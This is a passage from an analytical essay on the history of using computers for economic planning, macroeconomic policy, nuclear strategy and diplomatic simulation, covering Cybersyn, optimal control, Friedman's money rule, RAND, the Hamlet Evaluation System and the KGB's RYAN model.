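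The number of false alarms depends heavily on the limit chosen. Suppose 400 factories each send ten figures a day. If the program flags every figure more than two standard deviations from normal, it will raise about 180 alarms a day even when nothing is wrong, assuming the figures follow a bell curve. At three standard deviations, it will raise about 11. The second setting is far more useful to the people reviewing the alarms, but it will also miss more real problems while they are small.

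An arrangement like this could protect a factory's independence, because the ministry stays out of problems that the factory solves in time. It could just as easily remove that independence. A ministry that wants more control can narrow the limits and cut the three days to three hours, and the same program will then send it almost everything. Whether such a system is liberating or technocratic therefore depends on who can change the limits and the deadline.

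Cybersyn had its one real test in October 1972, when a strike threatened the government. According to the New York Times report, the system gained stature inside the government for helping it to outmanoeuvre the strikers. The operations room played no major part and never became fully operational. Planners learned that the communications network mattered more than computing power, of which Chile had very little. If one factory is about to run out of fuel and another has an idle truck, a telex message can connect them without anyone running a model. The network's effect is harder to judge, since the people who gave Cybersyn the credit belonged to the government that had paid for it.

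The *Mises Institute* article calls Cybersyn a central planning machine. This is hard to reconcile with the report it quotes, in which Beer was helping Allende find an alternative to the planned economies of Cuba and the Soviet Union. The article also argues that computing power was never the problem, which is a fair summary of what Mises believed.

On 11 September 1973 the Chilean military overthrew Allende, who died that day. Medina writes in *Project Cybersyn* that the coup also ended Cybersyn, a little over two years after Flores wrote his letter.

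### Did the failures show that it couldn't be done?

The Soviet Union never built OGAS, so its calculations were never tested, though people who think central planning is impossible sometimes cite it as proof. Cybersyn is even weaker evidence for their view. Its builders hadn't finished it when the country had a coup, so we can't know how it would have performed after ten stable years. Supporters of planning can't claim these cases either. Cybersyn helped the government through a strike, but that doesn't show it could have decided how much steel the country should make.

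The record is more damaging to the idea that feasibility depends mainly on computing. A national plan needs figures from people who may lose by supplying them, and it needs ministries to act on results that make them less important. Glushkov had promises from the two most senior men in the country, as well as a design, but he still couldn't get that cooperation. Any government that adopts such a system will have its own ministries, and a proposal that works only if they stop protecting their interests is missing an important part, though a defender of OGAS might blame bad luck or bad politics.

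The Soviet ministries' experience in the 1970s also gives some support to Hayek's side of the argument. Managers sent distorted reports before the ministries had computers and kept sending them afterwards. The Soviet Union had stronger reasons than any other country to want computers to fix this problem, but buying them did not. Better incentives or automatic measurement might still have worked.

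Nobody learned much about delegating decisions to computers, because in all three countries the computers only gave officials information and sometimes recommendations. Officials never had the chance to become dependent on them. Western governments used computers more narrowly, to forecast the effects of changing taxes, spending or interest rates, but there the computers were much more closely involved in decisions.

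## Should a computer set taxes, spending and money?

Western governments let firms decide what to produce, so their economists never needed a plan covering 12 million products. Governments wanted to steer totals such as unemployment, inflation and national income, and had only a few controls: taxes, public spending, interest rates and the amount of money in circulation. Even 1960s computers could handle a problem of this size. Economists argued instead about whether to trust the equations, and about what would happen once the public worked out what the computer would do.

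### From water to equations

In 1949 Bill Phillips, an engineer turned economist at the London School of Economics, built the first computer to steer an economy, a machine that used flowing water to simulate an imaginary one. *How Macroeconomists Lost Control of Stabilization Policy* (Chatelain and Ralf, 2020) describes it as a series of connected glass tubes in which the flow of water represented national income and a feedback system represented government policy. Phillips warned in 1954 that a policy might look satisfactory if economists calculated only where the economy would end up, yet still cause harmful swings on the way there. For example, a treasury that gets its unemployment figures six months late may still be adding to spending after the slump has ended.

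By the 1960s economists were building large econometric models, which are sets of equations with numbers estimated from past data. One equation might set household spending at 90 percent of after-tax income, and another might lower business investment when interest rates rise. The model that the Federal Reserve (the American central bank) developed with researchers at MIT and the University of Pennsylvania had hundreds of equations. Federal Reserve staff ran the model with different policies and collected the results in a book, which policymakers used to choose a policy. Some economists wanted to give them a single recommended policy instead.

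### The best policy in the model

They proposed to find that policy by *optimal control*, calculating the sequence of policy settings that best meets an objective in a given model. Engineers had developed the numerical methods for aerospace. *Interim Staff Report* (Kalchbrenner 1976), a confidential paper released in 2021, explained them to the Federal Reserve's policy committee. Optimal control also needs a *loss function*, a formula for how bad each outcome is. Economists usually square the amount by which each target is missed, multiply the square by a weight and add up the results.

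Kalchbrenner noted that every loss function has its own optimal policy. Suppose, with invented numbers, that unemployment is 3 points above its target, inflation is on target, and each point the government takes off unemployment adds a point to inflation. If the two targets have equal weight, the best policy cuts unemployment by 1.5 points, for a loss of 1.5² + 1.5² = 4.5. If inflation has double weight, the best cut is only 1 point.

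A real calculation covers several years, because a change in interest rates takes a long time to affect prices. But officials would carry out only the first three months of the plan, then feed in the latest figures and recalculate the whole plan. This makes the method less rigid than the word "optimal" suggests, though the Federal Reserve had a fairly complete picture of the economy only once a quarter, about six weeks late.

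Jeremy Bray, a Labour politician with a doctorate in mathematics, wanted to try this in Britain. In *Predictive Control of a Stochastic Model of the U.K. Economy*, Bray (1974) addressed the objection that no single authority controls an economy and that none would surrender its decisions to a formula. He replied that in Britain the government controlled Parliament and the Treasury instructed the Bank of England. He also had a sensible way to get the weights from politicians who would never write down a loss function. An economist would tell a minister how fast prices and consumer spending had risen last year, then ask the minister to score a further 1 percent of spending and 1 percent less inflation from 0 to 10. After a few more questions with different starting figures, the economist could work out the formula. Bray sketched possible answers for a Labour and a Conservative government.

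Bray then played the part of the Treasury in a small model of the economy, with random shocks, to see how well the existing informal methods worked. In one run he raised the value of the pound by 10 percent in two steps in 1976, then had to devalue it by 10 percent in 1977. He concluded that the results of several such runs were not clearly better than leaving policy alone. This cast doubt on human judgement, but Bray hadn't yet shown that a computer would do better, and he admitted that the improvement "may be slight". Budd makes the theoretical case for trying in *The Debate on Fine-Tuning*, arguing that even an economy that recovers by itself might recover faster if policy helps.

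The forecasts were less accurate than the plans required. According to Bray, British governments hardly ever chose a policy forecast to leave national income more than 0.5 percent off target in the year ahead. His own model's forecasts had a standard error of 1.75 percent.

### How much should a doubtful model do?

In 1967 the American economist William Brainard worked out what a policymaker should do when the effect of a policy is uncertain. Suppose a government wants to raise output by 10 units. A policy of size *u* raises output by *a* × *u*, where *a* averages 2 with a standard deviation of 1. A government that ignores the uncertainty divides 10 by 2 and sets *u* at 5.

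To see why this is too much, suppose that *a* is either 1 or 3, with equal chances. At *u* = 5, output rises by either 5 or 15, so the government misses by 5 either way, and the squared miss is 25. At *u* = 4, output rises by 4 or 12. The misses are 6 and 2, and their squares average (36 + 4) ÷ 2 = 20. In general, the expected squared miss is

(10 − 2*u*)² + *u*²

The first term is the miss if *a* takes its average value. The second is the variance, which grows with the size of the policy because a bigger policy magnifies any error in *a*. The sum is smallest at

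*u* = (2 × 10) ÷ (2² + 1²) = 4

If the standard deviation were 2 instead of 1, the best *u* would fall to 2.5. The government should therefore do less with a model it trusts less. Jerome Powell, as chair of the Federal Reserve, compared this to medicine, as quoted by the Banque de France: "when unsure of the potency of a medicine, start with a somewhat smaller dose."

Caution isn't always good advice. Suppose the policy is weak (*a* = 1) only in conditions where output would have risen by 5 anyway, and strong (*a* = 3) only where output would have fallen by 5. Then *u* = 5 hits the target exactly in both cases, and being cautious makes things worse. Kalchbrenner pointed out more generally that whether caution is right depends on how the uncertain quantities vary together, though he thought the conditions that justify very active policies were less likely to hold. Reinhart (2003), in *Making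 Monetary Policy in an Uncertain World*, notes that much later work has found exceptions. Alan Blinder, an economist who served at the Federal Reserve, summarized the principle by saying that policymakers should work out the right policy as if there were no uncertainty, "and then do less". He considered it extremely wise but, according to *The Implications of Uncertainty for Monetary Policy* (1999), admitted that it was not robust.

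Brainard's calculation also requires someone to estimate how uncertain the model is. Chatelain and Ralf quote William Barnett, who worked on rockets before joining the Federal Reserve's staff. Barnett said that every simulation he saw the staff give policymakers used only the best estimate of each number. A policymaker who sees only the estimate *a* = 2 has no reason to choose 4 over 5.

### The Ball report

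Britain held an official inquiry into whether its government should use these methods. In October 1975, the Treasury proposed an advisory committee to judge whether optimal control would be feasible and valuable inside the Treasury. R. J. Ball, the head of the London Business School, was its chairman (*Committee on Policy Optimisation*, in Hansard, the record of proceedings in Parliament, 1975).

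The committee reported in 1978, and Hansard (1978) repeats its figures on how the Treasury already used its model. About 20 people worked on the model, at a total cost of about £600,000 a year, including £130,000 for computer time. They ran it about 2,000 times a year, or roughly eight times every working day, at £65 a run. So the Treasury was already relying heavily on a computer, but its officials chose the questions and decided which answers were worth showing to ministers.

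Ten years later, Hall, Harnett and Stephenson (1988), in *Optimal control of stochastic non-linear models*, a Bank of England discussion paper, looked back at the difficulties identified in the report and listed three main objections to optimal control:

- Nobody knows which model of the economy is correct.
- It is hard to find a suitable objective.
- People change their behaviour when policy changes.

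The second objection was as much political as technical. In May 1978 the Conservative MP Terence Higgins suggested that ministers had no reason not to state their objectives explicitly, which would give the computer its loss function. Hansard (1978) records the minister's reply that the government would bear this in mind. Ministers did have a reason, because a chancellor who published a weight for unemployment would be telling voters how many jobs he would give up to cut inflation by a point. Weights that nobody has written down are also much easier to disown. But as Kalchbrenner pointed out, refusing to write them down doesn't remove the problem, because any decision about interest rates implies some set of weights.

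The government told the committee, in a reply recorded in Hansard's *Policy Optimisation*, that the Treasury would hire three more economists for research, use more academic consultants and give its academic panel a wider role. It would also continue to study what optimal control might contribute.

Hall and colleagues thought that by 1988 the first objection was the main one left. In an example using the Bank's model, which had about 600 variables, they had the computer choose the government spending that would keep Britain's current account (roughly, its trade balance with other countries) at zero from 1988 to 1990. The plan came close when they ignored random shocks, with a typical miss of about 20 on their measure. When they ran it 500 times with shocks, the average outcome missed by 71. They then recalculated the plan to allow for the shocks, and the miss fell to 11. This is a real improvement,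 but they tested the plan in the same model that had produced it, so the result doesn't show what would happen if the model was wrong about Britain.

### When people see the policy coming

Robert Lucas, an economist at the University of Chicago, raised the third objection in 1976. He argued that the numbers in an econometric model describe how people behaved under past policies, and that a new policy can change them. Dubarle had worried in 1948 about players who change the rules of the game in response to each result, and Lucas turned this worry into a criticism of the models that governments were using.

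Suppose that in past slumps, investment fell to 80 in the first half of the year. The government then surprised firms with a tax credit for buying machines, and investment recovered to 95 in the second half. In a model that accurately describes those slumps, the credit adds 15, so the government has a computer grant one in every slump. Firms soon learn to expect the credit and put off their orders until it arrives, so investment falls to 65 and then jumps to 110. The total for the year is the same as before, but the swing is three times as large.

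Engineers don't have this problem, because a rocket can't learn how its guidance system works. In *Macroeconomic Policy Design and Control Theory*, Currie says the crucial difference between the two fields is that economic policymakers are trying to control "intelligent systems".

Policy also distorts the data that economists use to build their models. Central banks raise interest rates when they expect inflation, so high rates often come just before rising prices in the data. An economist who overlooks this can build a model in which higher rates cause inflation. A computer using that model would cut rates just as prices were starting to rise quickly. Chatelain and Ralf show that some widely used statistical models of the 1980s and later did produce estimates with the wrong sign. But they think Lucas went too far in claiming that economists could not, even in principle, separate the effects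 of policy from the reactions to it. They see this as a hard measurement problem that economists should have worked on instead of giving up on control. Blinder complained in 1982 that people only had to scream "Lucas critique!" to end a conversation.

In 1977 Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott found a problem that remains even if the model is right and includes people's expectations. Suppose unemployment is 6 percent when inflation matches people's expectations, and falls by one point for each point of unexpected inflation. The government wants 4 percent unemployment and zero inflation, and it promises zero inflation. Its computer minimises the sum of the squared misses from the two targets.

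If the computer keeps its promise, unemployment is 6 percent and the loss is 2² + 0² = 4. But if people believe the promise, the computer can do better by breaking it. With 1 percent inflation, unemployment falls to 5 percent and the loss is 1² + 1² = 2. People who understand the program will therefore expect 1 percent inflation, in which case the computer's best choice is 1.5 percent. They will then expect 1.5 percent, and so on. The process stops at 2 percent, where another surprise is no longer worth the extra inflation. Unemployment is back at 6 percent, and the loss is 2² + 2² = 8, twice what it would be if the computer had kept its promise, even though it made the best available choice at every step.

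Wiener worried about machines that people couldn't stop in time, but here the country would benefit from a machine that would not depart from its original instructions, either on its own or at someone's urging. However, a government can reprogram its computer. The public will believe the promise only if a law or a constitution makes reprogramming difficult, and such a law could bind human officials just as well.

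### Friedman's computer

Milton Friedman, the best-known opponent of this kind of steering, also wanted to give the job to a computer, but a very simple one. By 1960 he was arguing that the stock of money should grow at a fixed rate "year-in and year-out", whatever the economy was doing. In a talk to members of Congress (Friedman 1984, in *Monetary Policy Structures*), he said that if the Federal Reserve had taken his advice twenty years earlier and increased the money supply by 3 percent a year, it would have become a modest accounting agency, and people would have noticed that "you might as well replace it with a computer".

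Friedman thought the Federal Reserve had refused because nobody would call its chairman the second most important person in the country if he only carried out a mechanical task. He didn't accuse the officials of dishonesty, but thought people easily persuade themselves that whatever is good for them is good for the country. His explanation is plausible, but it would explain the refusal equally well if the officials were right, and Friedman acknowledged that he might be wrong.

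Friedman still held this view at the end of his life. Mankiw (2007), in *Mac or PC?*, reprints part of an interview that *The Wall Street Journal* published on 22 January 2007, about two months after Friedman's death. Asked whether a computer should run monetary policy, Friedman replied, "Yes. Of course it depends very much on how the computer is programmed." He had in mind steady growth in the money supply of 3 to 5 percent a year. He accepted that a wise and talented manager would sometimes do better, but thought this would be rare, and he was sure that the computer would prevent any major inflation or depression.

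The rule relies on the fact that total spending equals the amount of money multiplied by its *velocity*, the number of times a year that the average dollar is spent. If velocity is steady and money and output both grow by 3 percent, spending also grows by 3 percent and prices stay the same. Someone still has to choose the growth rate for money, and the choice is important. If output grew by 3 percent but money grew by 5 percent, the top of Friedman's range, prices would rise by nearly half over twenty years.

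The usual reply is that velocity isn't steady. Answering questions after his 1984 talk, Friedman himself estimated that new kinds of bank account had cut velocity by about 11 percent, because people who could earn interest on their deposits wanted to hold more money. If velocity fell that much in one year, Friedman's computer would still increase the money supply by just 3 percent. Total spending would then fall by about 8 percent, which would probably mean a severe recession.

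Friedman adjusted for the shift by reducing the money figures by 8 percent before putting them into his forecasting equations. He predicted inflation of 6 to 8 percent by the end of 1984, but it was about 4 percent. This counts against the rule, because the relationship it depends on had shifted. It also supports his distrust of experts, since he was one of the world's leading authorities on money and still got the forecast wrong after adjusting for the shift.

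Kalchbrenner had made a more general criticism in 1976. He argued that, in theory, a central bank should treat the money supply as information about the economy instead of as a target. If money grows unexpectedly because people have moved their savings into a new kind of account, the central bank may not need to do anything, but one with a fixed target would have to raise interest rates. He left open whether this mattered much in practice. Supporters of money targets thought that most of the benefit would come from actually controlling the money supply, and that more complicated responses would add little.

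Several central banks tried money targets in the 1970s and 1980s, but without a computer to enforce them. Friedman complained that the Federal Reserve had sabotaged its own targets. If money was supposed to rise from 100 to 105 and reached 108, the next year's target started from 108, so the bank never had to correct its mistake. It also used several definitions of money and could switch between them. *British Monetary Targets, 1976 to 1987* (Hotson, 2020) describes how a broad measure of money played a key role in British policy for about a decade. In the early 1980s, that measure grew much faster than the government had planned, yet inflation fell. A computer that enforced the targets would have squeezed the economy harder during an already deep recession.

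### A rule or a model?

Delegating to Friedman's computer is almost the opposite of delegating to the Treasury's model. Anyone with the published money figures and a pocket calculator could check whether Friedman's computer was following its instructions. The Treasury's equations were also public, in a £2 manual, but a reader could not have worked out next year's budget from them. The Treasury's model uses far more information, which helps when something unusual happens, such as a change in how people use banks. It also gives the officials who run it more opportunities to adjust the answer.

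Supporters of simple rules often say that they work tolerably well whichever model of the economy is correct. Hall and colleagues found no strong theoretical basis for this claim. They suggested that a simple rule might seem robust only because it does so little that changing the model hardly affects the result. That is a fair criticism of the claim that simple rules perform well, but Friedman mainly wanted to avoid disasters and would happily have accepted somewhat worse performance to do so.

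In 1993 the economist John Taylor proposed a simple rule that responds to events. In its usual form, the rule sets the central bank's interest rate at 4 percent when inflation is 2 percent and output is normal. The rate rises by 1.5 points for each extra point of inflation, and by half a point for each percent that output is above normal. If inflation reaches 4 percent with output normal, the rate should be 7 percent. Chatelain and Ralf credit the rule's success with making feedback respectable in economics again. The rule is easy to program, but Taylor didn't want to replace anyone with a computer, and central banks have treated his formula as a reference point for their decisions.

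Kalchbrenner wrote in 1976 that no one "seriously advocates" letting the optimal solutions of econometric models determine policy, then or in the foreseeable future. Central-bank economists now use machine learning for some forecasting, but in 2026 committees of people still vote on interest rates at the Federal Reserve and the Bank of England. On the scale of delegation, their computers inform decisions and sometimes recommend them. Friedman wanted to go much further. By 1984 he preferred a constitutional amendment freezing the amount of currency and bank reserves, a rule that wouldn't need a computer. The amendment would keep politicians from changing the rule for their own benefit, but also from suspending it if the velocity of money suddenly fell by 11 percent.

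## Could computers choose strategy or predict a foreign government?

Economists who wanted to use computers to manage inflation could test their equations on decades of figures. Nuclear strategists had almost no data to test theirs on, and diplomats had plenty of history but could not rerun it. Researchers still developed calculations for both strategy and diplomacy. Many of the methods came from the RAND Corporation, a research institute in California that began as a project for the US Air Force after the Second World War.

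### What RAND calculated

RAND's mathematicians developed von Neumann's game theory, at first mostly for games in which one side's loss is the other's gain. In an invented example, an attacker can bomb a city worth 6 points or an air base worth 3, and the defender has enough fighters to protect only one of them. A protected target loses nothing. If the defender always guards the city, the attacker will hit the base every time and gain 3. The defender does better by choosing at random, guarding the city two times in three. An attack on the city then gains 6 × ⅓ = 2 on average, and an attack on the base gains 3 × ⅔ = 2, so the attacker can't expect more than 2 whatever it does.

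Nobody can improve on this answer if the values really are 6 and 3 and each side cares only about beating the other. Those assumptions don't come from the mathematics. Somebody has to decide what a city is worth, and that losing one would be as bad for the defender as losing two bases.

The Pentagon got more use out of systems analysis, which compares policies by their calculated costs and effects. In the early 1950s a RAND team under Albert Wohlstetter compared ways of basing American bombers. It found that a surprise attack could destroy many of them at their planned overseas bases, and that keeping them in the United States and using the overseas bases for refuelling would be cheaper and safer. The team assumed that the United States should be able to bomb the Soviet Union, and worked out how to do it.

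An earlier RAND study had gone less well. It recommended large numbers of cheap propeller aircraft, and Air Force officers complained that it gave no weight to the lives of the crews. Suppose a propeller fleet costs $1 billion and loses 2,000 airmen in a war, while a jet fleet costs $1.5 billion and loses 500. The propeller fleet is the better choice if only dollars count. But the jets save 1,500 lives for an extra $500 million, so they are the better choice for anyone willing to pay more than about $333,000 to save an airman. Analysts who leave out the crews because they don't want to put a price on a life are in effect valuing those lives at zero.

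When Robert McNamara became Secretary of Defense in 1961, he brought in RAND economists, including Charles Hitch and Alain Enthoven. Enthoven and Wayne Smith later published one of the Pentagon's calculations in *How Much Is Enough?* (1971). By that estimate, 400 one-megaton warheads would kill about 30 percent of the Soviet population and destroy about three quarters of Soviet industry. With 800 warheads, deaths would rise to 39 percent, but damage to industry would hardly change. McNamara used results like this to resist demands for more missiles.

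The calculation shows where extra warheads stop adding much damage, but not whether that is how much damage it takes to deter Soviet leaders, or whether inflicting it could ever be right. McNamara had to decide those questions himself, with the computers' output serving only as information or advice. His generals, however, now had to argue against a table of figures.

### Did the numbers hide the choices?

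Anatol Rapoport, who worked on game theory at the University of Michigan, attacked strategists' use of it in *Strategy and Conscience* (1964). He accepted the mathematics but objected that strategists kept thinking in terms of winning, when the two superpowers could both lose a great deal.

Rapoport emphasized a game now called the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose each of two countries can arm or disarm. If both disarm, each gains 5 points. If both arm, each loses 5. If only one arms, it gains 10 and the other loses 10. Each country does better by arming, whatever the other does, since 10 is better than 5 and −5 is better than −10. So both arm, and both end up 10 points worse off than if they had disarmed. Rapoport thought more strategic skill couldn't help with this, because the players have to start by asking what they should do together, and a strategist who advises only one side has already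 ruled out that question.

Philip Green, a political scientist, argued in *Deadly Logic* (1966) that much of the supposed science of deterrence was political opinion expressed in numbers. Analysts who calculated how many bombers would survive a surprise attack started from the assumption that Soviet leaders might attack if the odds were good enough, which was the claim that most needed defending. They hardly ever included disarmament among the options they compared.

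The analysts had a good reply. A general who prefers the jet fleet by instinct is also putting a price on his airmen's lives, but nobody else can see it, and he may not know it himself. Once an analyst writes down the $500 million and the 1,500 lives, a critic can object to the price. Rapoport and Green could criticise the strategists' assumptions in such detail largely because the strategists had published them.

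This defence works only for assumptions that somebody has written down. The RAND team could quickly have added a column for dead airmen to its table. It's much harder to add one for the chance that building more bombers will frighten the other side into building more too, because nobody knows the figure. Such factors tend to be left out of the calculation, and people reading the result may forget that they are missing. A general's hunch can take them into account, though it can also reflect a personal preference for jets.

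### Grading the hamlets

In October 1966 McNamara asked the CIA to design a computer-based system to measure progress in the Vietnamese countryside, where American and South Vietnamese forces were competing with communist insurgents for control of the villages. The resulting Hamlet Evaluation System operated from 1967 to 1973. Feichtinger (2022), in *Computing Counterinsurgency*, describes it as a demographic database combined with monthly surveys, and says it was already highly controversial at the time.

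American district advisers filled in the surveys. In the original version, they graded each hamlet on 18 indicators, half of them about security and half about development, such as schools, clinics and local government. The computer turned the grades into an overall letter from A to E, with V for hamlets under communist control. Officials counted A, B and C as relatively secure.

An average of this kind can hide the most important information. If an A counts as 5 and an E as 1, a hamlet with excellent schools and clinics where guerrillas come in most nights might get 5 on all nine development indicators and 2 on all nine security indicators. Its average would be 3.5, well inside the range that counts as secure, though a villager who had to pay taxes to the guerrillas would probably not call it secure. The designers had decided that good development scores could offset poor security scores,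 but anyone in Saigon looking at a map of coloured dots would have seen only the overall letter grade.

The grades were also doubtful. An adviser might be responsible for dozens of hamlets, some too dangerous to visit, and usually depended on interpreters and Vietnamese officials. Those officials wanted to show progress, and so did the adviser's own superiors, just as Soviet factory managers wanted to look good in Moscow. The military knew about the problem and ordered an evaluation in February 1967, while the system was still new. It received the Army Concept Team in Vietnam's *Hamlet Evaluation System Study* (1968) fifteen months later. In a revised version of the system in 1970, advisers answered more factual questions and the computer calculated the grades using a formula they didn't know, which made it harder for them to aim for a particular letter. This also meant that the people who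 wrote the formula decided what counted as secure, rather than people who had seen the hamlet.

At the end of 1967 the system rated about two thirds of the population as living in relatively secure places. A few weeks later the communists attacked cities across South Vietnam in the Tet offensive. This badly damaged the system's reputation, a bit unfairly, since it graded hamlets and was never presented as a way to predict the enemy's plans for the cities.

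The data weren't worthless either. Decades later, *The Dynamics of Violence in Vietnam* used them to study the killing of civilians and found, as existing theory predicted, that it depended on how much territory each side controlled. Purely invented ratings would be unlikely to produce that pattern. But the data could still mislead an official who wanted to know whether the war was being won that month, because a general tendency to grade too generously inflates the total even if it does little harm to a comparison of thousands of hamlets.

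### Playing at nations

Diplomacy is harder to put into numbers than bombers or clinics. Harold Guetzkow, a social scientist at Northwestern University, tried to get around this by keeping human participants in his simulations. According to *Harold Guetzkow*, a web page in his honour, his parents took him to Europe in 1930, when he was about 15, and he saw the First World War battlefields in northern France. They troubled him deeply, and he wondered how to prevent war.

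In his Inter-Nation Simulation, which he began in the late 1950s, small groups of people played the leaders of invented countries. They decided how much to spend on arms and on consumer goods, and could trade, form alliances, threaten each other and go to war. The players conducted the diplomacy themselves, and fixed formulas were used to calculate the results of their decisions, including how the public reacted. A leader who spent heavily on arms was safer from attack, but his people had less to consume, which lowered their satisfaction and raised the chance that he would lose office.

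Many people used the simulation to teach. William Coplin, who compared its assumptions with ordinary theories of international relations, wrote that a number of universities across the United States had adopted it. Before considering whether it resembled the world, Nardin and Cutler (1969), in *Reliability and Validity of Some Patterns of International Interaction*, checked whether its results were consistent. They measured how strongly different kinds of behaviour went together in two series of runs. The strength of the relationship differed by 0.20 or more between the two series in only 2 of 21 comparisons, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.

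So the simulation was fairly consistent. A good model of the world must be consistent, but consistency is only weak evidence that a model is good, since a clock that is always an hour slow is also consistent. Nardin and Cutler then tested validity separately by comparing the simulation's patterns with observed ones. Even if these matched well, a diplomat who knew that countries that trade with each other tend to threaten each other less would still not know what Moscow would do on a particular day.

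The Pentagon wanted a version without the people, and in the early 1960s the Raytheon company built it a computer model called TEMPER (Technological, Economic, Military and Political Evaluation Routine). The model represented dozens of countries by equations for their economies, forces and attitudes to each other. It was about as close as anyone in the 1960s came to the machine in Darrach's article that would simulate the entire Soviet state. Economic models of the time used years of figures for spending and output, but no such figures exist for how hostile one government feels towards another, so Raytheon had to rely on judgement for a great many of TEMPER's numbers. Nobody seems to have convincingly tested its forecasts against real events.

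In 1985 people were still arguing about what such tests could prove. *Global Models*, a review of a book in Guetzkow's honour, complained that too many simulations reduced world politics to relations between nations. It also objected to the idea of validity in which researchers adjust the model to fit a reality that stays constant. Dubarle had raised the same difficulty in 1948.

### Replaying 1914

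Charles and Margaret Hermann, who worked with Guetzkow, tested a political simulation by starting it in the summer of 1914, shortly before the First World War. The US Navy paid for the research through a weapons-testing station at China Lake, California, and first issued it in 1963 as part of a series of studies in deterrence. Researchers at Stanford supplied diplomatic documents from the weeks before the war. In the version published in 1967, the Hermanns used personality tests to find players who resembled the leaders of 1914, and disguised the countries so that the players wouldn't repeat what they had learned at school.

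They ran the simulation only twice, which is far too few. Suppose that the situation in July 1914 would have led to war four times out of five. A perfect simulation run twice would still produce at least one peaceful ending 36 percent of the time. A useless simulation that chose between war and peace by tossing a coin would produce war both times 25 percent of the time. More runs would reduce this uncertainty, but they wouldn't solve the deeper problem that 1914 happened only once. If a run ends in peace, the simulation may be wrong, or the real leaders may have been unlucky.

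Ithiel de Sola Pool and Allan Kessler took a more modest approach in "The Kaiser, the Tsar, and the Computer" (1965). Pool was an MIT political scientist who had helped found Simulmatics, a company that simulated American voters for the Democrats in the 1960 election. Pool and Kessler's program simulated what the German and Russian emperors noticed during the crisis, without trying to predict whether there would be a war. It received messages about events and applied findings from psychology about which ones a busy person attends to. For example, people take more notice of news that is about themselves, comes from someone they trust, or fits what they already believe.

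Suppose the Kaiser has time for only five of twenty messages and believes Britain will stay neutral. A report that supports this belief from a cousin he likes might get 8 points for attention, while a warning from an ambassador he distrusts might get 3 and miss the top five. By the end of the week his picture of the crisis is badly wrong, even though nobody has lied to him. Pool and Kessler could compare the picture that built up in the program with what historians knew about the real emperors.

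Pool and Kessler's simulation is more believable than a simulation of a whole government because it tries to do less. But Pool and Kessler, like the Hermanns, knew how the crisis had ended. Anyone who knows the outcome can adjust the rules until the program produces it, perhaps without meaning to. A foreign ministry would need the program to work on an unfinished crisis. Enthusiasts hoped that once researchers trusted a simulation, governments could use it to try out policies too dangerous to test in reality. In the West, this idea doesn't seem to have got much beyond classrooms and research contracts.

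### A score for the Soviet Union

The KGB, the Soviet security and intelligence service, presented a computer model of the strategic balance to its government. The most detailed description is in *The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990), a secret review by the US President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board that was declassified in 2015 with some passages still blacked out. The program was called RYAN or VRYAN, from the Russian for a surprise nuclear missile attack.

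According to the board, the KGB developed the model in the mid-1970s and told the Politburo later in the decade that it couldn't assess the balance between the superpowers without such a model. The model had about 40,000 weighted elements, reportedly based on the military, political and economic factors that had decided the Second World War. About 200 KGB employees fed it new data, and the state planning agency supplied secret figures on the budget, the labour force, natural resources and currency reserves. The Politburo reportedly received monthly results.

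The model fixed the combined power of the United States at 100 and scored the Soviet Union against it. Its experts thought a score of 60 would make the Soviet Union safe from an American first strike, though they preferred 70. By 1984 the score had fallen to 45. If it dropped below 40, the KGB and the military would tell the political leaders that they could no longer guarantee the country's security. One partly censored passage also mentions a Soviet attack within a few weeks of the score falling below 40.

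A score like this depends heavily on its weights. Suppose it had only two elements, steel and computers, and the Soviet Union made 120 percent as much steel as the United States but only 10 percent as many computers. With equal weights, the Soviet score would be 65, which is safe. If computers counted for 70 percent and steel for 30, the same figures would give a score of 43, close to the danger line.

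Measuring everything against America also meant that a country's score fell whenever America grew faster. If the Soviet Union starts at 50 and grows stronger by 2 percent a year while the United States grows stronger by 4 percent, the Soviet score drops to 41 after ten years. This happens even though the Soviet Union is stronger than it has ever been, and even if nobody in Washington has thought about attacking it.

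The KGB's analysts treated the computer's score as a measure of danger because they assumed that the United States might attack if it ever became decisively superior. The computer had no information about whether this was true. It added up 40,000 figures on strength, and its users took the precise result as an answer about American intentions, but they had assumed those intentions before running the program. Green makes the same complaint about American deterrence theory, and it fits the Soviet model even better.

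The board also described American simulations that roughly imitated the Soviet model. In these, Soviet forces hit by a surprise attack could deliver only about 1,500 warheads, a quarter of the 6,100 they needed for their military objectives. That was still nearly four times the 400 warheads that Enthoven and Smith thought would destroy most of a superpower's industry, although they were counting one-megaton warheads and many of the Soviet ones were smaller. A Pentagon analyst of McNamara's time could have concluded that the Soviet Union was quite safe, but the result looked like a disaster to Soviet planners because they wanted to be able to win the war.

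### How much did RYAN matter?

The board wrote that it was "not clear" how much the model drove the Politburo's thinking, and it found no evidence that anyone had tied the model to military plans. But it suspected that the approach appealed to Soviet leaders, since almost all of them had trained as engineers and the model was supposed to turn a confusing situation into a scientific measurement.

RYAN was also the name of a large effort to collect warning signs, and accounts often confuse the two. From 1981, Soviet intelligence services watched for American preparations for a surprise attack. Miles reports in *The War Scare That Wasn't* (2020) that their lists of signs included unusually full car parks at government buildings, big blood drives, the mass slaughter of livestock and the evacuation of museums. According to The Conversation's *How the world reached the brink of nuclear war*, agents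 sent in facts without context, and analysts in Moscow tried to confirm a hypothesis instead of examining the situation.

Counting related reports as separate evidence is dangerous. Suppose a car park is twice as likely to be full before a war as in normal times, and an analyst initially puts the odds of an attack at 1 to 1,000. One report of a full car park should raise them to 2 to 1,000. If five agents report five full car parks and the analyst treats each report as separate evidence, the odds rise to 32 to 1,000, or about 3 percent. But if all five are full because of the same budget meeting, the reports should count as one. An agent who explained about the meeting could have prevented the error, but the system didn't ask for explanations.

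Historians disagree sharply about whether any of this frightened Soviet leaders. In 1984 the US intelligence community said that Soviet leaders saw no real danger of imminent war. The board thought this was a serious mistake, and the CIA (1997) also came to think that the Soviet alarm was closer to genuine fear than to propaganda. The National Security Archive (2015), a Washington research group that spent 12 years getting the board's report released, says the report shows the war scare was real. In an earlier collection of documents, it had concluded that the Soviets were both bluffing and afraid.

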